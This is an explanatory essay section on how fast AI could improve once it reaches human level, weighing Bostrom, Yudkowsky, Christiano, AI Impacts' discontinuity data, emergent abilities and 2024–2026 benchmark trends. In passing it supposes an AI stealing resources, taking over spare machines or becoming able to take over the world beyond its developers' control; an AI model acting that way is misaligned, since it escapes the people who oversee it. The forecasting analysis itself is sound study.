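Unlike text, hardware has to be paid for. Bostrom estimated that a project could scale up an AI that runs on a personal computer by a factor of thousands for only a million dollars, and that with cloud services it wouldn't have to wait for the hardware to be delivered. An AI that already runs on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to scale. Bostrom conceded that the first human-level AI might need a supercomputer, and gave that as one reason he couldn't exclude a slow takeoff.

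Fodor argues that developers with a promising system would almost certainly already be running it on nearly as much hardware as they could plausibly get. He doubts they would spend years on primitive machines and scale up only at the last moment. AI Impacts agrees that if hardware is a cheap way to improve AI, it would be surprising for developers to leave it unused until the end. The group would expect a discontinuity only if the opportunity to gain from extra hardware appeared suddenly, and it knows of no particular reason why that would happen.

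The dispute is largely about who builds the first human-level AI. A commenter in *Superintelligence 6* notes that human-level ability might let an AI earn or steal resources that its developers never had, but thinks this matters only for a project like "9 men in a basement". A government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have bought the hardware. The companies behind the leading language models are much closer to the government programme, since they train their models on very large computer clusters.

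Extra hardware also helps only if the AI's software can use it. Fodor points out that many algorithms run little faster on additional processors unless programmers can split the work into steps that run side by side, and working out how to do this may take a long time. The AI could help, but only as far as its existing hardware allowed. He therefore expects gradual progress, in which slightly better algorithms let the AI use slightly more hardware, which in turn helps it improve the algorithms again. Bostrom was more optimistic about using extra hardware to run an AI faster or in more copies, though he granted that using it to improve the quality of the AI's thinking is less straightforward.

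One commenter in *Superintelligence 6* estimated that a combined overhang might increase effective computing power a millionfold within two years, with a factor of 1,000 from buying or renting more machines and another 1,000 from engineers making the program more efficient. Another participant asked why the developers wouldn't have made most of these improvements before the system reached human level, unless the previous system had been much worse. Even if the estimate is right, effective computing power would double about every five weeks, and if ability kept pace, which is doubtful, the result would be a moderate takeoff.

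Even the richest project would have one kind of hardware overhang. Developers generally need more computing power to search for a good design than to train a system, and more to train it than to run it. By the time they have found and trained a human-level AI, they should own enough hardware to run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts accepts this but doubts it would cause a discontinuity. When a company releases a better audio player, it can copy the program onto millions of machines, but on each machine the new player replaces one that was only slightly worse.

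For example, suppose a developer can run 10,000 copies of an AI that does research. If each new copy is 5% more productive than the old version, total output rises by 5%. If the old version was useless for research, the developer gains the equivalent of 10,000 researchers overnight. Both cases use the same amount of hardware, but only the second is a leap, because the new AI is much better than the old one. AI Impacts therefore concludes that easy copying may amplify an existing discontinuity, but that it is hard to see how it could introduce one.

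Bostrom's hardware argument isn't circular either, because it rests on prices and delivery times, which are matters of fact. A small project that made a large software breakthrough could scale up its hardware within days. But the argument gives no reason to expect such a breakthrough.

Overhangs are also one-off events, as a commenter in *Superintelligence 6* notes. Once an AI has read the available text and taken over the spare machines, further growth needs another source. The commenter concludes that the case for fast growth must rest on a huge increase in optimization power, and suspects that Bostrom intended this. Fodor's list of circular arguments leaves out this argument, although Bostrom states explicitly that a takeoff could be fast even with constant or moderately rising recalcitrance if optimization power grew quickly enough.

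Some of that increase would come from money and attention, whose effect is uncertain. *Superintelligence 6* looks at renewable energy, where government funding in rich countries rose steeply around the time of the 1979 oil crisis. Several measures of technical progress hardly responded, and some of the curves are almost straight. This is only one technology, but it suggests that a surge in investment doesn't necessarily speed up progress. The rest of the increase would come from the AI's own work. A model of that process could derive the pace of improvement from the strength of the feedback, whereas the two-subsystem model has to assume it.

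## What other reasons are there to expect a sudden gain in one component?

A component of an AI could improve suddenly even if people did all the research. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, and Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, examined arguments for expecting this. Neither was convinced, though Grace added that she was probably missing something, since many people who had thought about the subject disagreed with her. To supply the premise missing from Bostrom's two-subsystem model, an argument has to show that a general subsystem will go from about human level to far beyond it within days, or within months for a moderate takeoff.

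### Humans and chimpanzees

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated just a few million years ago, but only humans build power stations. If a small biological change made that much difference, a small change to an AI might do the same. Yudkowsky also argues that natural selection doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each further gain, because getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative, to *Homo erectus*. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified" but stands by the rough conclusion. If he is right, recalcitrance did not rise steeply on the way to human intelligence, though it may not have fallen either.

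Christiano replies that chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because natural selection never favoured usefulness. Traits that affect reproduction change gradually, while other traits can change very quickly as a by-product. AI developers want useful systems at every stage, so he expects usefulness to rise much more steadily in AI than it did in apes.

A commenter on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, offers the analogy of someone who has studied physics for years, takes up abstract algebra to work on general relativity, and learns it much faster than a beginner would. Their scores on an algebra test would jump suddenly without any unusual change in their scores on a physics test.

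AI Impacts makes a similar reply. Natural selection favoured short-term physical and social success, and humans may not be disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If so, someone breeding apes for human-like work could probably have produced apes with chimp-sized brains that were only somewhat worse at it than people. Human success may also come more from groups sharing innovations through language than from clever individuals.

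Christiano adds that the probability of his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Let s be the chance that human abilities would have shot up anyway, through changes in what selection favoured, if intelligence has no natural thresholds. Then, by Bayes' theorem,

new odds of thresholds ≤ old odds / s

Suppose someone starts with a 10% probability that intelligence has such thresholds. The human case can raise this to at most 18% if s is 50%, or 69% if s is 5%. So the dispute is largely about how plausible Christiano's explanation was before anyone looked at the human record. Yudkowsky answers that theories that explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high prior probability.

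Yudkowsky gives this answer in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange that opens with his comments on Christiano's essay. He grants that generality should develop at least somewhat differently when developers aim for it. But he argues that natural selection adds a few genes at a time, and humans became capable in a great many fields at once. He infers that some small addition to a chimp-like brain brings very wide competence, whatever selection favoured. The brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals was later good enough for nuclear engineering. In another exchange, Yudkowsky and Ngo, he suggests that complicated systems often contain thresholds, so AI will probably have some too. That may be right, but it doesn't show that any of those thresholds is near human level.

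Ngo splits Christiano's reply into two claims. He gives 50% to the first, that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had favoured culture all along. He gives only 30% to the second, that AI developers will continually pursue whatever makes their systems more capable, because they might look in the wrong direction for years and miss a simple but powerful change. If the claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 15%, and one commenter asks why Ngo doesn't therefore move a long way towards fast takeoff. Ngo answers that he moves only slightly because, with each further layer of the argument, he is less confident that it still concerns the right thing.

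His doubt about the first claim comes from how culture accumulates. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations. That is 10 generations at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Culture could therefore become useful rather suddenly as copying gets better. A commenter objects that some skills are easier to copy than others. Animals that can pass on fishing but not house-building already have some culture, and the number of skills they can pass on may grow gradually. Ngo gives slightly more weight to an explanation that favours Christiano, which is that selection among individuals was slow to promote language because it is useless to an individual with nobody to talk to.

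Machine learning may also lack the obstacle to accumulating knowledge that culture removed for humans. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the analogy between human evolution and AI training. (A "sharp left turn" is a sudden, broad gain in an AI's capabilities.) Before culture, most of what an animal learned died with it, and only its genes carried over. Once people could pass on what they knew, knowledge accumulated far faster than genes could change. AI developers already train each new system on a vast store of accumulated text, so they have no comparable barrier left to remove.

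Evidence from large language models has mostly supported Christiano here. GPT-3, released in 2020, was far below human level at most work, but it could draft and summarise text, which no chimpanzee can. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that such systems were more general than an animal at a similar stage, though shallower. Later models became more useful over a series of releases. On the other hand, one fairly simple method, predicting text at ever larger scale, produced competence in many fields at once. This fits better with Yudkowsky's view that a narrow technology can bring broad ability than with the expectation that developers would build each ability separately.

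The evidence from human evolution isn't circular, because interpreting the fossil record doesn't require assuming a fast AI takeoff. It mainly supports a change of rate, because brains grew gradually while achievements accelerated. It would support a jump in level if developers made the crucial small change between one release and the next. But we can't use it to estimate how long an AI takeoff would last, because there is no reason to think the timescales of evolution and AI research are proportional. Humans separated from chimpanzees in roughly the last 1% of the history of complex animals, and 1% of the seventy years of AI research is about eight months. If we count only the 10,000 years since farming began, the same conversion gives about ten hours. Yudkowsky makes a looser conversion, from 10,000 years to a month or possibly an hour. Depending on the conversion, the result can be a fast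 or a moderate takeoff.

### A key insight or a last missing part

*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a version of Bostrom's missing-insight scenario, in which AI goes straight from brute-force pattern matching to true intelligence. The reasoning, as AI Impacts sets it out, is that a simple technology takes only a few discoveries, so each has to bring a large share of the total gain. Intelligence might be simple, because evolution found it relatively quickly and because playing Go might already require nearly all the mental moves that other intellectual work does. If researchers have already found the right algorithm, though, the remaining work is mostly hardware and adjustment, and no new discovery will bring a sudden gain.

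The fewer discoveries progress depends on, the larger each leap is on average. Suppose AI has to gain 100 points over 20 years. If this takes 200 discoveries of half a point each, each is worth about five weeks of average progress, but if it takes five discoveries of 20 points each, each is worth four years. When discoveries are equally large and evenly spaced, each is worth the time between them. A ten-year jump therefore requires either discoveries that come ten years apart or one that is much larger than the rest.

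Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which of these cases is more like AI. Hanson held that useful knowledge consists of many small pieces found by many people, so no single discovery adds very much to the total. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also held that no single AI would contribute more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science, though Hanson had not confirmed this wording. AI Impacts adds that society has invented many simple things and large discontinuities are still rare, so even a simple algorithm for intelligence probably wouldn't cause one.

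Hanson's view counts against a single dominant insight, but it doesn't rule out a sudden gain from adding the last missing piece. Small pieces make progress smooth only if an incomplete set is worth something. If an AI needs all 200 pieces before it works at all, adding the last one produces the whole 100-point gain, even though that piece is counted as only half a point.

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of something usually comes first because it is easier to work out how to make. He also argues that important insights have almost always appeared long before anyone needed them, or in a weak form that people then improved over a long period. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats his argument as partly common sense, since anyone who can build something impressive this year could probably have built a less impressive version last year. Christiano doesn't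 rely on Hanson's claims that minds are messy and have many parts, which he thinks distract from this stronger argument.

Christiano's argument also requires that a slightly worse AI would transform the world almost as much as an incredibly intelligent one. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about this claim. Yudkowsky accepts that one can always find forerunners, but denies that having 95% of the technology brings 95%, or even 10%, of the effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. AlphaGo, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind, added little to earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in Go. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, greatly outperformed even its own predecessor by combining many ideas that existed separately elsewhere.

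Christiano thinks Yudkowsky exaggerates how far DeepMind's game-playing programs departed from the trend. He would plot playing strength against spending as well as time, because the work on Go passed from lone programmers to a large, well-funded team. A technology is easier to improve suddenly when people have spent little on it. By the time anyone builds very powerful AI, he expects the industry to have invested trillions of dollars, leaving few easy gains for one team to find. Low spending could also explain the sudden gain in protein folding, where most of AlphaFold's competitors were academic groups. It wouldn't explain why Bitcoin had no forerunner, but a currency depends on everyone else using it, so it may be a poor guide to how a research tool would develop.

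Investment can also smooth out a threshold in usefulness. AI Impacts gives the example of a gun that becomes a hundred times as useful once its bullets exceed 500 metres per second, when existing guns manage 100. Manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500. Bullet speed may then jump, but value for money doesn't, because the better gun is also far more expensive. This argument assumes that people know where the threshold is and how much they would gain by crossing it. If nobody knows that one more component would make an AI work, nobody will pay extra for an early, inefficient version.

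Christiano also replies to the idea of a threshold of universality, beyond which an AI can keep learning until it masters anything. Since universality would be extremely useful, designers should build it in as early as possible, even if the system is slow or expensive. The first universal AI would then be weak. Yudkowsky finds this very plausible, but says the AI may not stay weak for years. If the result excites its developers, they may run it with a hundred times as much computing power.

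Their disagreement also leads to a different version of the two-subsystem model. In the 2021 exchange Christiano adds the output of AI to that of people, whereas Bostrom's system uses whichever subsystem is better:

total output = x + y

where x is the human contribution and y the AI's. Suppose x stays at 100, while y starts at 1 and doubles every year. The AI's contribution overtakes the human one after 6.6 years. With Bostrom's rule, output would stay at 100 until then and immediately start doubling every year. With Christiano's, it grows by 14% in year 5, 24% in year 6, 39% in year 7 and 56% in year 8. People see the acceleration coming, because even a weak AI adds something. Christiano accordingly expected AI to take about a year, not weeks, to become twice as impactful once it matched human output. He asked why an AI would overtake people only when it was already doubling every ten seconds.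 That could happen if the AI contributed nothing until very late, but then someone has to explain why.

Coding assistants provide a partial test. Christiano predicted in 2021 that there would be "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and that they would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Yudkowsky thought Codex, OpenAI's first code-writing model, had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Since then, such systems have gone from completing lines of code to carrying out long programming tasks, through many releases by competing companies, which is close to Christiano's forecast. But Yudkowsky had accepted that primitive systems would write simple programs before a takeoff, so this record doesn't refute his view of what happens later.

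Recent insights also had weaker early forms. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, in 2017 as a better way to translate, and developers needed several more years and far more computing power to get to GPT-3. Training models to reason at length before answering sharply raised their mathematics scores from late 2024, but users had been getting better answers since 2022 by asking models to work step by step. These cases support Christiano's view, though the breadth of what GPT-3 could do surprised many people who knew GPT-2.

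A key insight or a missing part would make the AI's level of ability jump, so it would replace Bostrom's two-subsystem model rather than support it. We also can't infer from a jump how fast the AI would improve afterwards. The jump could produce a fast takeoff by itself only if it took the AI most of the way from human level to far beyond it, and past insights are not evidence that one that large remains to be found.

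### Training runs

A neural network improves very fast during training, and developers can measure this without assuming anything about takeoff. But Christiano thinks this speed matters much less than how far the finished system surpasses the one developers could have trained six months earlier.

Suppose a 60-day training run raises a network's score from 0 to 50 points, and the best system of the previous year scored 45. During the run, the network improves at an average rate of about 300 points a year. The best available system has improved by 5 points in a year, about one-sixtieth of that rate. For most of the run, the network is catching up with its predecessor. Premise 4 of the two-subsystem argument requires fast improvement beyond human level, but the fast improvement in a training run normally happens at levels that earlier systems have already passed.

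Christiano gives an economic reason to expect that an AI able to take over the world would have a good predecessor. If a developer can raise the money to train such an AI, someone could have raised half as much six months earlier, trained one that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits for six months. Yudkowsky answers that *Homo erectus* was also a predecessor, only slightly worse than modern humans. Half the training doesn't have to produce half the effect if the last part takes the AI over a threshold. He also doubts that the developers of the earlier system could control it well enough to profit from it.

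The gap between finished systems depends partly on how much developers scale up at once. GPT-3 came out a little over a year after GPT-2 and had more than a hundred times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Yudkowsky and Christiano both discuss what happens when an exciting result suddenly attracts more resources. Such increases are easier when budgets are small. A company can go from spending a few million dollars on a run to a few hundred million, but going from a few billion to a few hundred billion would strain the largest companies in the world.

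Yudkowsky expects the first very powerful AI to be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. If he is right, outsiders could see a large jump between products even though the developers saw small steps. Training speed would then make takeoff more surprising to the public, but it would not be a reason to expect a jump between one prototype and the next.

### Nuclear weapons

Christiano considers nuclear weapons the best historical counterexample to his principle that worse versions come first, and he points to specific physical causes. Splitting uranium nuclei releases millions of times as much energy as burning or detonating the same mass of chemicals, and no explosive in between is physically possible. A chain reaction also needs a large minimum amount of material. The outcome of a war depends heavily on how much energy each weapon carries.

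The minimum amount comes from the way neutrons multiply. A neutron that splits a uranium atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms or escape. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, one initial neutron leads to a total of

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons, which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 1,000 when k is 0.999. At 1 or above, the sum has no limit. Adding uranium to a pile raises k, because a neutron passes more atoms before it can escape. Each layer of uranium changes the pile only slightly, but one of them takes k past 1.

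In Yudkowsky's account of Fermi's pile, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay, and without them k would have been just under 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. A continuous change in the design can therefore cause an abrupt change in the rate. In a nuclear explosion, k is much higher, perhaps around 2.3. Whether self-improving AI has a similar threshold depends on the strength of its feedback.

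The first nuclear bombs were a jump in the level of explosive power per unit of mass. AI Impacts notes that they were not obviously a jump in cost-effectiveness, as its reasoning about guns would predict. Critics of the cost-effectiveness measure answer that the important change was that such a weapon was possible at all. Both can be right, since a general who needs a single aircraft to destroy a city may care little about the cost per tonne of TNT equivalent. Similarly, AI could improve modestly per dollar while the abilities of the most expensive system jump sharply.

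*Uncontrollable super powerful explosives* presents an imagined dialogue between a "Gradualist" and a "Catastrophist" who don't know that nuclear weapons are possible. Readers have to judge the arguments by what the two could have known. A Gradualist who extrapolated from the history of chemical explosives would have been badly wrong. But the same method would have given good forecasts for most other technologies, so this failure justifies giving a sudden leap some probability but isn't enough reason to expect one.

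AI has only loose counterparts to the physical causes. One of Christiano's readers suggested that a better algorithm might change how quickly the number of steps a problem takes grows with its size. For a million items, a method that needs n² steps takes a trillion, while one that needs n log n takes about 20 million, which makes it about 50,000 times as fast. The step from chemical to nuclear energy is larger still. Christiano replied that he knew of no such discovery that had made a significant economic difference, and that his view would change a lot if they turned out to be common. The counterpart to a minimum scale is also loose, since small language models work, though less well than large ones.

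Competition with people may be the best parallel to war's sensitivity to small advantages. An AI slightly worse than human workers might be worth little, while a small improvement might let it replace them. AI Impacts doubts that this produces a sharp threshold, because people differ in skill and an AI's advantage varies from task to task. An employer can give the AI the tasks it does well and leave the rest to staff.

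Even nuclear weapons, which brought a jump in explosive power, took years to develop. Chemists discovered fission in late 1938, and the first bomb exploded in July 1945. Fermi's pile sustained a chain reaction two and a half years before that, though it produced almost no power. By then physicists understood neutrons well enough for Fermi to calculate that the pile would become critical between its 56th and 57th layers. They had tested the component separately and knew how it would affect the whole. Yudkowsky grants that nobody understands AI well enough to make a calculation like Fermi's.

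## How often has progress jumped ahead of its trend?

Nuclear weapons show that progress can jump far ahead of its trend, but one famous case can't show how often this happens. To find out, Katja Grace and her colleagues collected historical records of progress in fields from bridge building to superconductors. They published the results in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020).

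They compare each new record with the trend before it. In an example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, some quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. A gain of 200 units would take 100 years at the old rate, and it took five, so the invention is a jump of 95 years. In general,

size of jump = (gain / earlier yearly gain) − years since the previous record

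The formula subtracts the time that has passed, so a century of stagnation followed by a hundred years' worth of progress doesn't count as a jump. AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is at least 10 years long and large if it is at least 100. It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new record to be a real departure from it.

The group examined 38 trends and found 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. Most came from sparse or irregular records. Only 14 were both large and robust, and they came from ten events, including an Egyptian pyramid, a long-range gun of the First World War and the atomic bomb.

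### Planes, missiles and telegraphs

For about eighty years before the First World War, each new record for crossing the Atlantic by passenger liner was a little faster than the last. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across nonstop in a modified bomber, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimates that this put the speed of carrying a military payload across the ocean 351 years ahead of its earlier trend.

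Planes had become fast gradually, though. Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the record average speed of a liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But a non-stop crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and planes kept getting faster during the sixteen years it took to reach that range. This is a real example of a gate, because range had to pass a threshold before speed counted. It also shows how a component can develop behind a gate without anyone paying for something useless, since fast planes had plenty of uses over land.

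The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend on the same measure. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must start fast to cross the Atlantic. Even the shortest crossing requires about 7,000 knots, so a slower missile could not have made it. Grace notes that people could have predicted the jump by watching rockets improve faster than planes. The record for crossings alone would not have revealed that progress.

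The size of a jump can depend as much on the measure chosen as on the invention. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put the speed of sending a 140-character message 2,085 years ahead of its trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump can also depend on the trend chosen. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a faster-than-exponential curve that fits the data.

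Some jumps mark the start of faster progress. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducts had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it from about 30 kelvin to over 90, equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace found sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She suggests that a jump makes further fast progress more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Part of this overlap probably comes from the method. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts keeps extrapolating the old rate until it has seen two surprising records in a row, so the first results of a faster period count as jumps.

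### What base rate does the history support?

To find jumps, AI Impacts researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, social media, a bounty for readers and image searches for graphs with abrupt rises, then favoured those that looked promising and had usable data. Twelve of the 38 trends they studied, or 32%, contained a large robust jump. Because the search favoured trends with jumps, AI Impacts treats this share as something like an upper bound for technology in general.

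In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere used a less selective sample of 50 technologies, taken from a Wikipedia list whose editors probably weren't thinking about jumps. He judged that 12 of them had undergone a big jump. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the rate is 4 in 50, or roughly 10%. His judgments are subjective, since he mostly relied on encyclopedia articles. However, an AI Impacts researcher compared the two lists and found seven technologies that Sempere had rated as likely big jumps and AI Impacts had also examined. AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of them. If the same share of Sempere's 12 passed the test, the rate would again be about 10%.

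The same researcher warned that the entries differ greatly in breadth. "Robotics" covers many technologies, so it is more likely than "condoms" to contain a jump somewhere. AI is also a broad category, and we would learn little about takeoff from a jump in diagnosing cancer. Sempere himself raised his estimate for AI to about 30%, but admitted he had no principled way to make the adjustment.

For takeoff, we need the chance that a jump carries AI past human level in particular. In AI Impacts' trends, 14% of all progress came from large robust jumps, so a given level of progress had about a one-in-seven chance of being reached in one. This figure is more relevant than the trends' average of one large robust jump per thousand years, which suggests a chance of only 1% per decade, because that average includes centuries in which hardly anything changed. One in seven is probably too high for an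 ordinary technology, since AI Impacts chose trends that were likely to jump. The chance is still far from negligible, and Grace writes that large jumps were more common than she had thought.

One of Sempere's readers considers the exercise nearly useless for judging risk, arguing that almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, even the Industrial Revolution. The reader thinks the test should be whether people outside the field had time to notice and react. Sempere replied that he had counted such cases as jumps. For example, he classed radar as a discontinuity because it developed so quickly during the Second World War, even though it improved through several versions.

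### Emergent abilities

Language models seemed to provide examples of sudden gains in AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, but scores rose sharply at that size. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing when given a single example, and its developers suspected a flaw in the design. Google's PaLM, with a similar design but three times as many parameters, later did better than chance.

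In the best-known reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the scoring creates most of these jumps. If a sum has a five-digit answer and only a fully correct answer earns credit, a model that gets four digits right scores the same as one that gets none. When they rescored GPT-3's answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance under the original scoring. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing.

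The same arithmetic applies to any task with many steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which is ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 50-step task | Length completed half the time |
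|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 92% | 1.5% | 8 steps |
| 94% | 4.5% | 11 steps |
| 96% | 13.0% | 17 steps |
| 98% | 36.4% | 34 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 69 steps |

As accuracy per step rises smoothly by nine percentage points, the system goes from almost never completing the whole task to completing it more often than not. An employer who needs all 50 steps would see a useless system become useful, while someone who measured single steps would see nothing unusual and could have used the formula to predict the jump in completed tasks.

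Real models don't follow the formula exactly. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, and asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each step right would get all 15 steps right in 86% of attempts. Qwen3-32B, the best performer in that experiment, was almost perfect on the first step but fell below 50% within 15 steps. One reason was that models were more likely to make mistakes when their context contained their own earlier ones. Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem.

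A misleading score can make smooth progress look abrupt, but this doesn't explain every apparent jump. Wei and colleagues considered this explanation in 2022 and found it incomplete. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested it on two large sets of exam questions by replacing right-or-wrong marks with the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to climb only once the model's "loss", its overall error in predicting text, fell below a certain level.

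Another survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticises the statistic that Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps across BIG-Bench. The statistic divides the total rise in a score by the median step from one model to the next. If four successively larger models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total rise is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the result is 8.5. That is too low to count as emergent, even though the last step is 70 points.

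Chance also affects when an ability appears. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that on some tasks, networks of the same size and design, started from different random numbers, either succeed or fail, with few in between. This remained true under a continuous score. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed small language models through training, with ten random starts for each of five sizes. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that the model had already seen once. The probability of the right answer stayed tiny for a long time, then shot up between one saved version of the model and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, but on average it came earlier in larger models.

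The jump coincided with a change in the network's attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns from the version just after the jump into the version just before it, the older version showed most of the gain. The rest of the network was therefore nearly ready before the jump and lacked only one part. This is good evidence that gates exist inside AI systems, though only for narrow skills in very small models.

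It also explains how abrupt gains can add up to smooth progress. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each suddenly and at a random time during training. Each new skill raises the model's average score across all the skills by only a tenth of a percentage point, so the average climbs almost steadily. It would jump only if the model learned many skills at once, or if one skill unlocked many others.

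*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook-style account from October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears when the metric, prompt or group of questions changes, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it. The jump on the number-sequence task has a known mechanism, but many of the cases from 2022 have never been checked in these ways.

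### The record since 2024

Composite measures of AI show faster progress but no jump. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Growth has been steady since then. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, which is at most a few weeks ahead of the trend.

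If the earlier rate of about 8 points a year had continued after April 2024, AI would have reached its September 2026 level roughly two years later. That gap is well short of the ten-year minimum AI Impacts sets for a substantial jump. But the minimum suits technologies with centuries of history better than it suits AI. At the current rate, a ten-year jump would be 150 points, and the index has risen by only 41 since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. An overnight leap of 30 points would count as only two years of progress, though it would surely alarm people who work with AI.

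METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put this "time horizon" at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure. The faster doubling since 2024 is again a change of rate, and it is compatible with slowing gains in accuracy. In the formula for multi-step tasks, a model's horizon roughly doubles whenever its error rate halves, and each halving adds fewer percentage points of accuracy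 than the last.

The time horizon has become less useful for detecting jumps, because METR is running out of sufficiently long tasks. In May 2026 it estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and cautioned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. That lower bound roughly fits the earlier trend. But METR could not have confirmed it if the true figure had been 160 hours, which is more than three doublings higher, or about ten months of progress at one doubling every 89 days.

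Results on ARC-AGI-3, a difficult test from the ARC Prize Foundation, look very different. The test consists of small interactive games that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. The foundation reported these results for the best model at three dates in 2026:

| Date and model | Score | Points won for each point missed |
|---|---|---|
| March, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | 0.005 |
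| July, Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | 0.43 |
| September, GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.68 |

In percentage points, progress more than tripled in speed, from about 7 points a month between March and July to 24 a month between July and September. But the ratio in the last column roughly tripled each month in the first period and grew slightly more slowly in the second, so on that scale there was rapid exponential growth throughout, with no acceleration. Neither scale is wrong, and three results are too few to show which would have made better forecasts.

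Test conditions also affect scores. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% when the foundation ran it with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. That was 37 points higher than the 62.7% it scored the same day with the foundation's standard software. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores, because the foundation uses the standard software for every company's models.

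New AI tests also have a selection effect. Their designers look for tasks that current systems fail, so scores start near zero, where even large improvements may not show. A model that is ten times as close to solving a game may still not solve it. When scores do rise, they can rise very steeply, and people remember the tests where this happened. AI Impacts' researchers chose trends in much the same way.

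A smooth index therefore can't rule out rapid improvement in one component, because averaging can hide sudden gains on individual tests. If the Epoch index kept to its trend between March and September 2026, it rose by only six or seven points while the best ARC-AGI-3 score rose from almost zero to well over 50%. The steep rise on ARC-AGI-3 is also weak evidence that general ability jumped. Testing components separately gives earlier warning if the scores include partial credit.

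The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in a little over five months. If general ability went from human level to far beyond it in the same time, the takeoff would be moderate by Bostrom's definition, whether or not the rise looked like a jump when plotted.

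## Can a feedback loop produce fast progress that was not assumed?

Bostrom's two-subsystem model takes the pace of improvement as an input. In a feedback loop, each improvement changes how soon the next one comes, so a model of the loop can produce fast progress that was not assumed. Whether it does depends on how strongly the system responds to its own improvements, which people may be able to measure before progress speeds up.

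### Criticality

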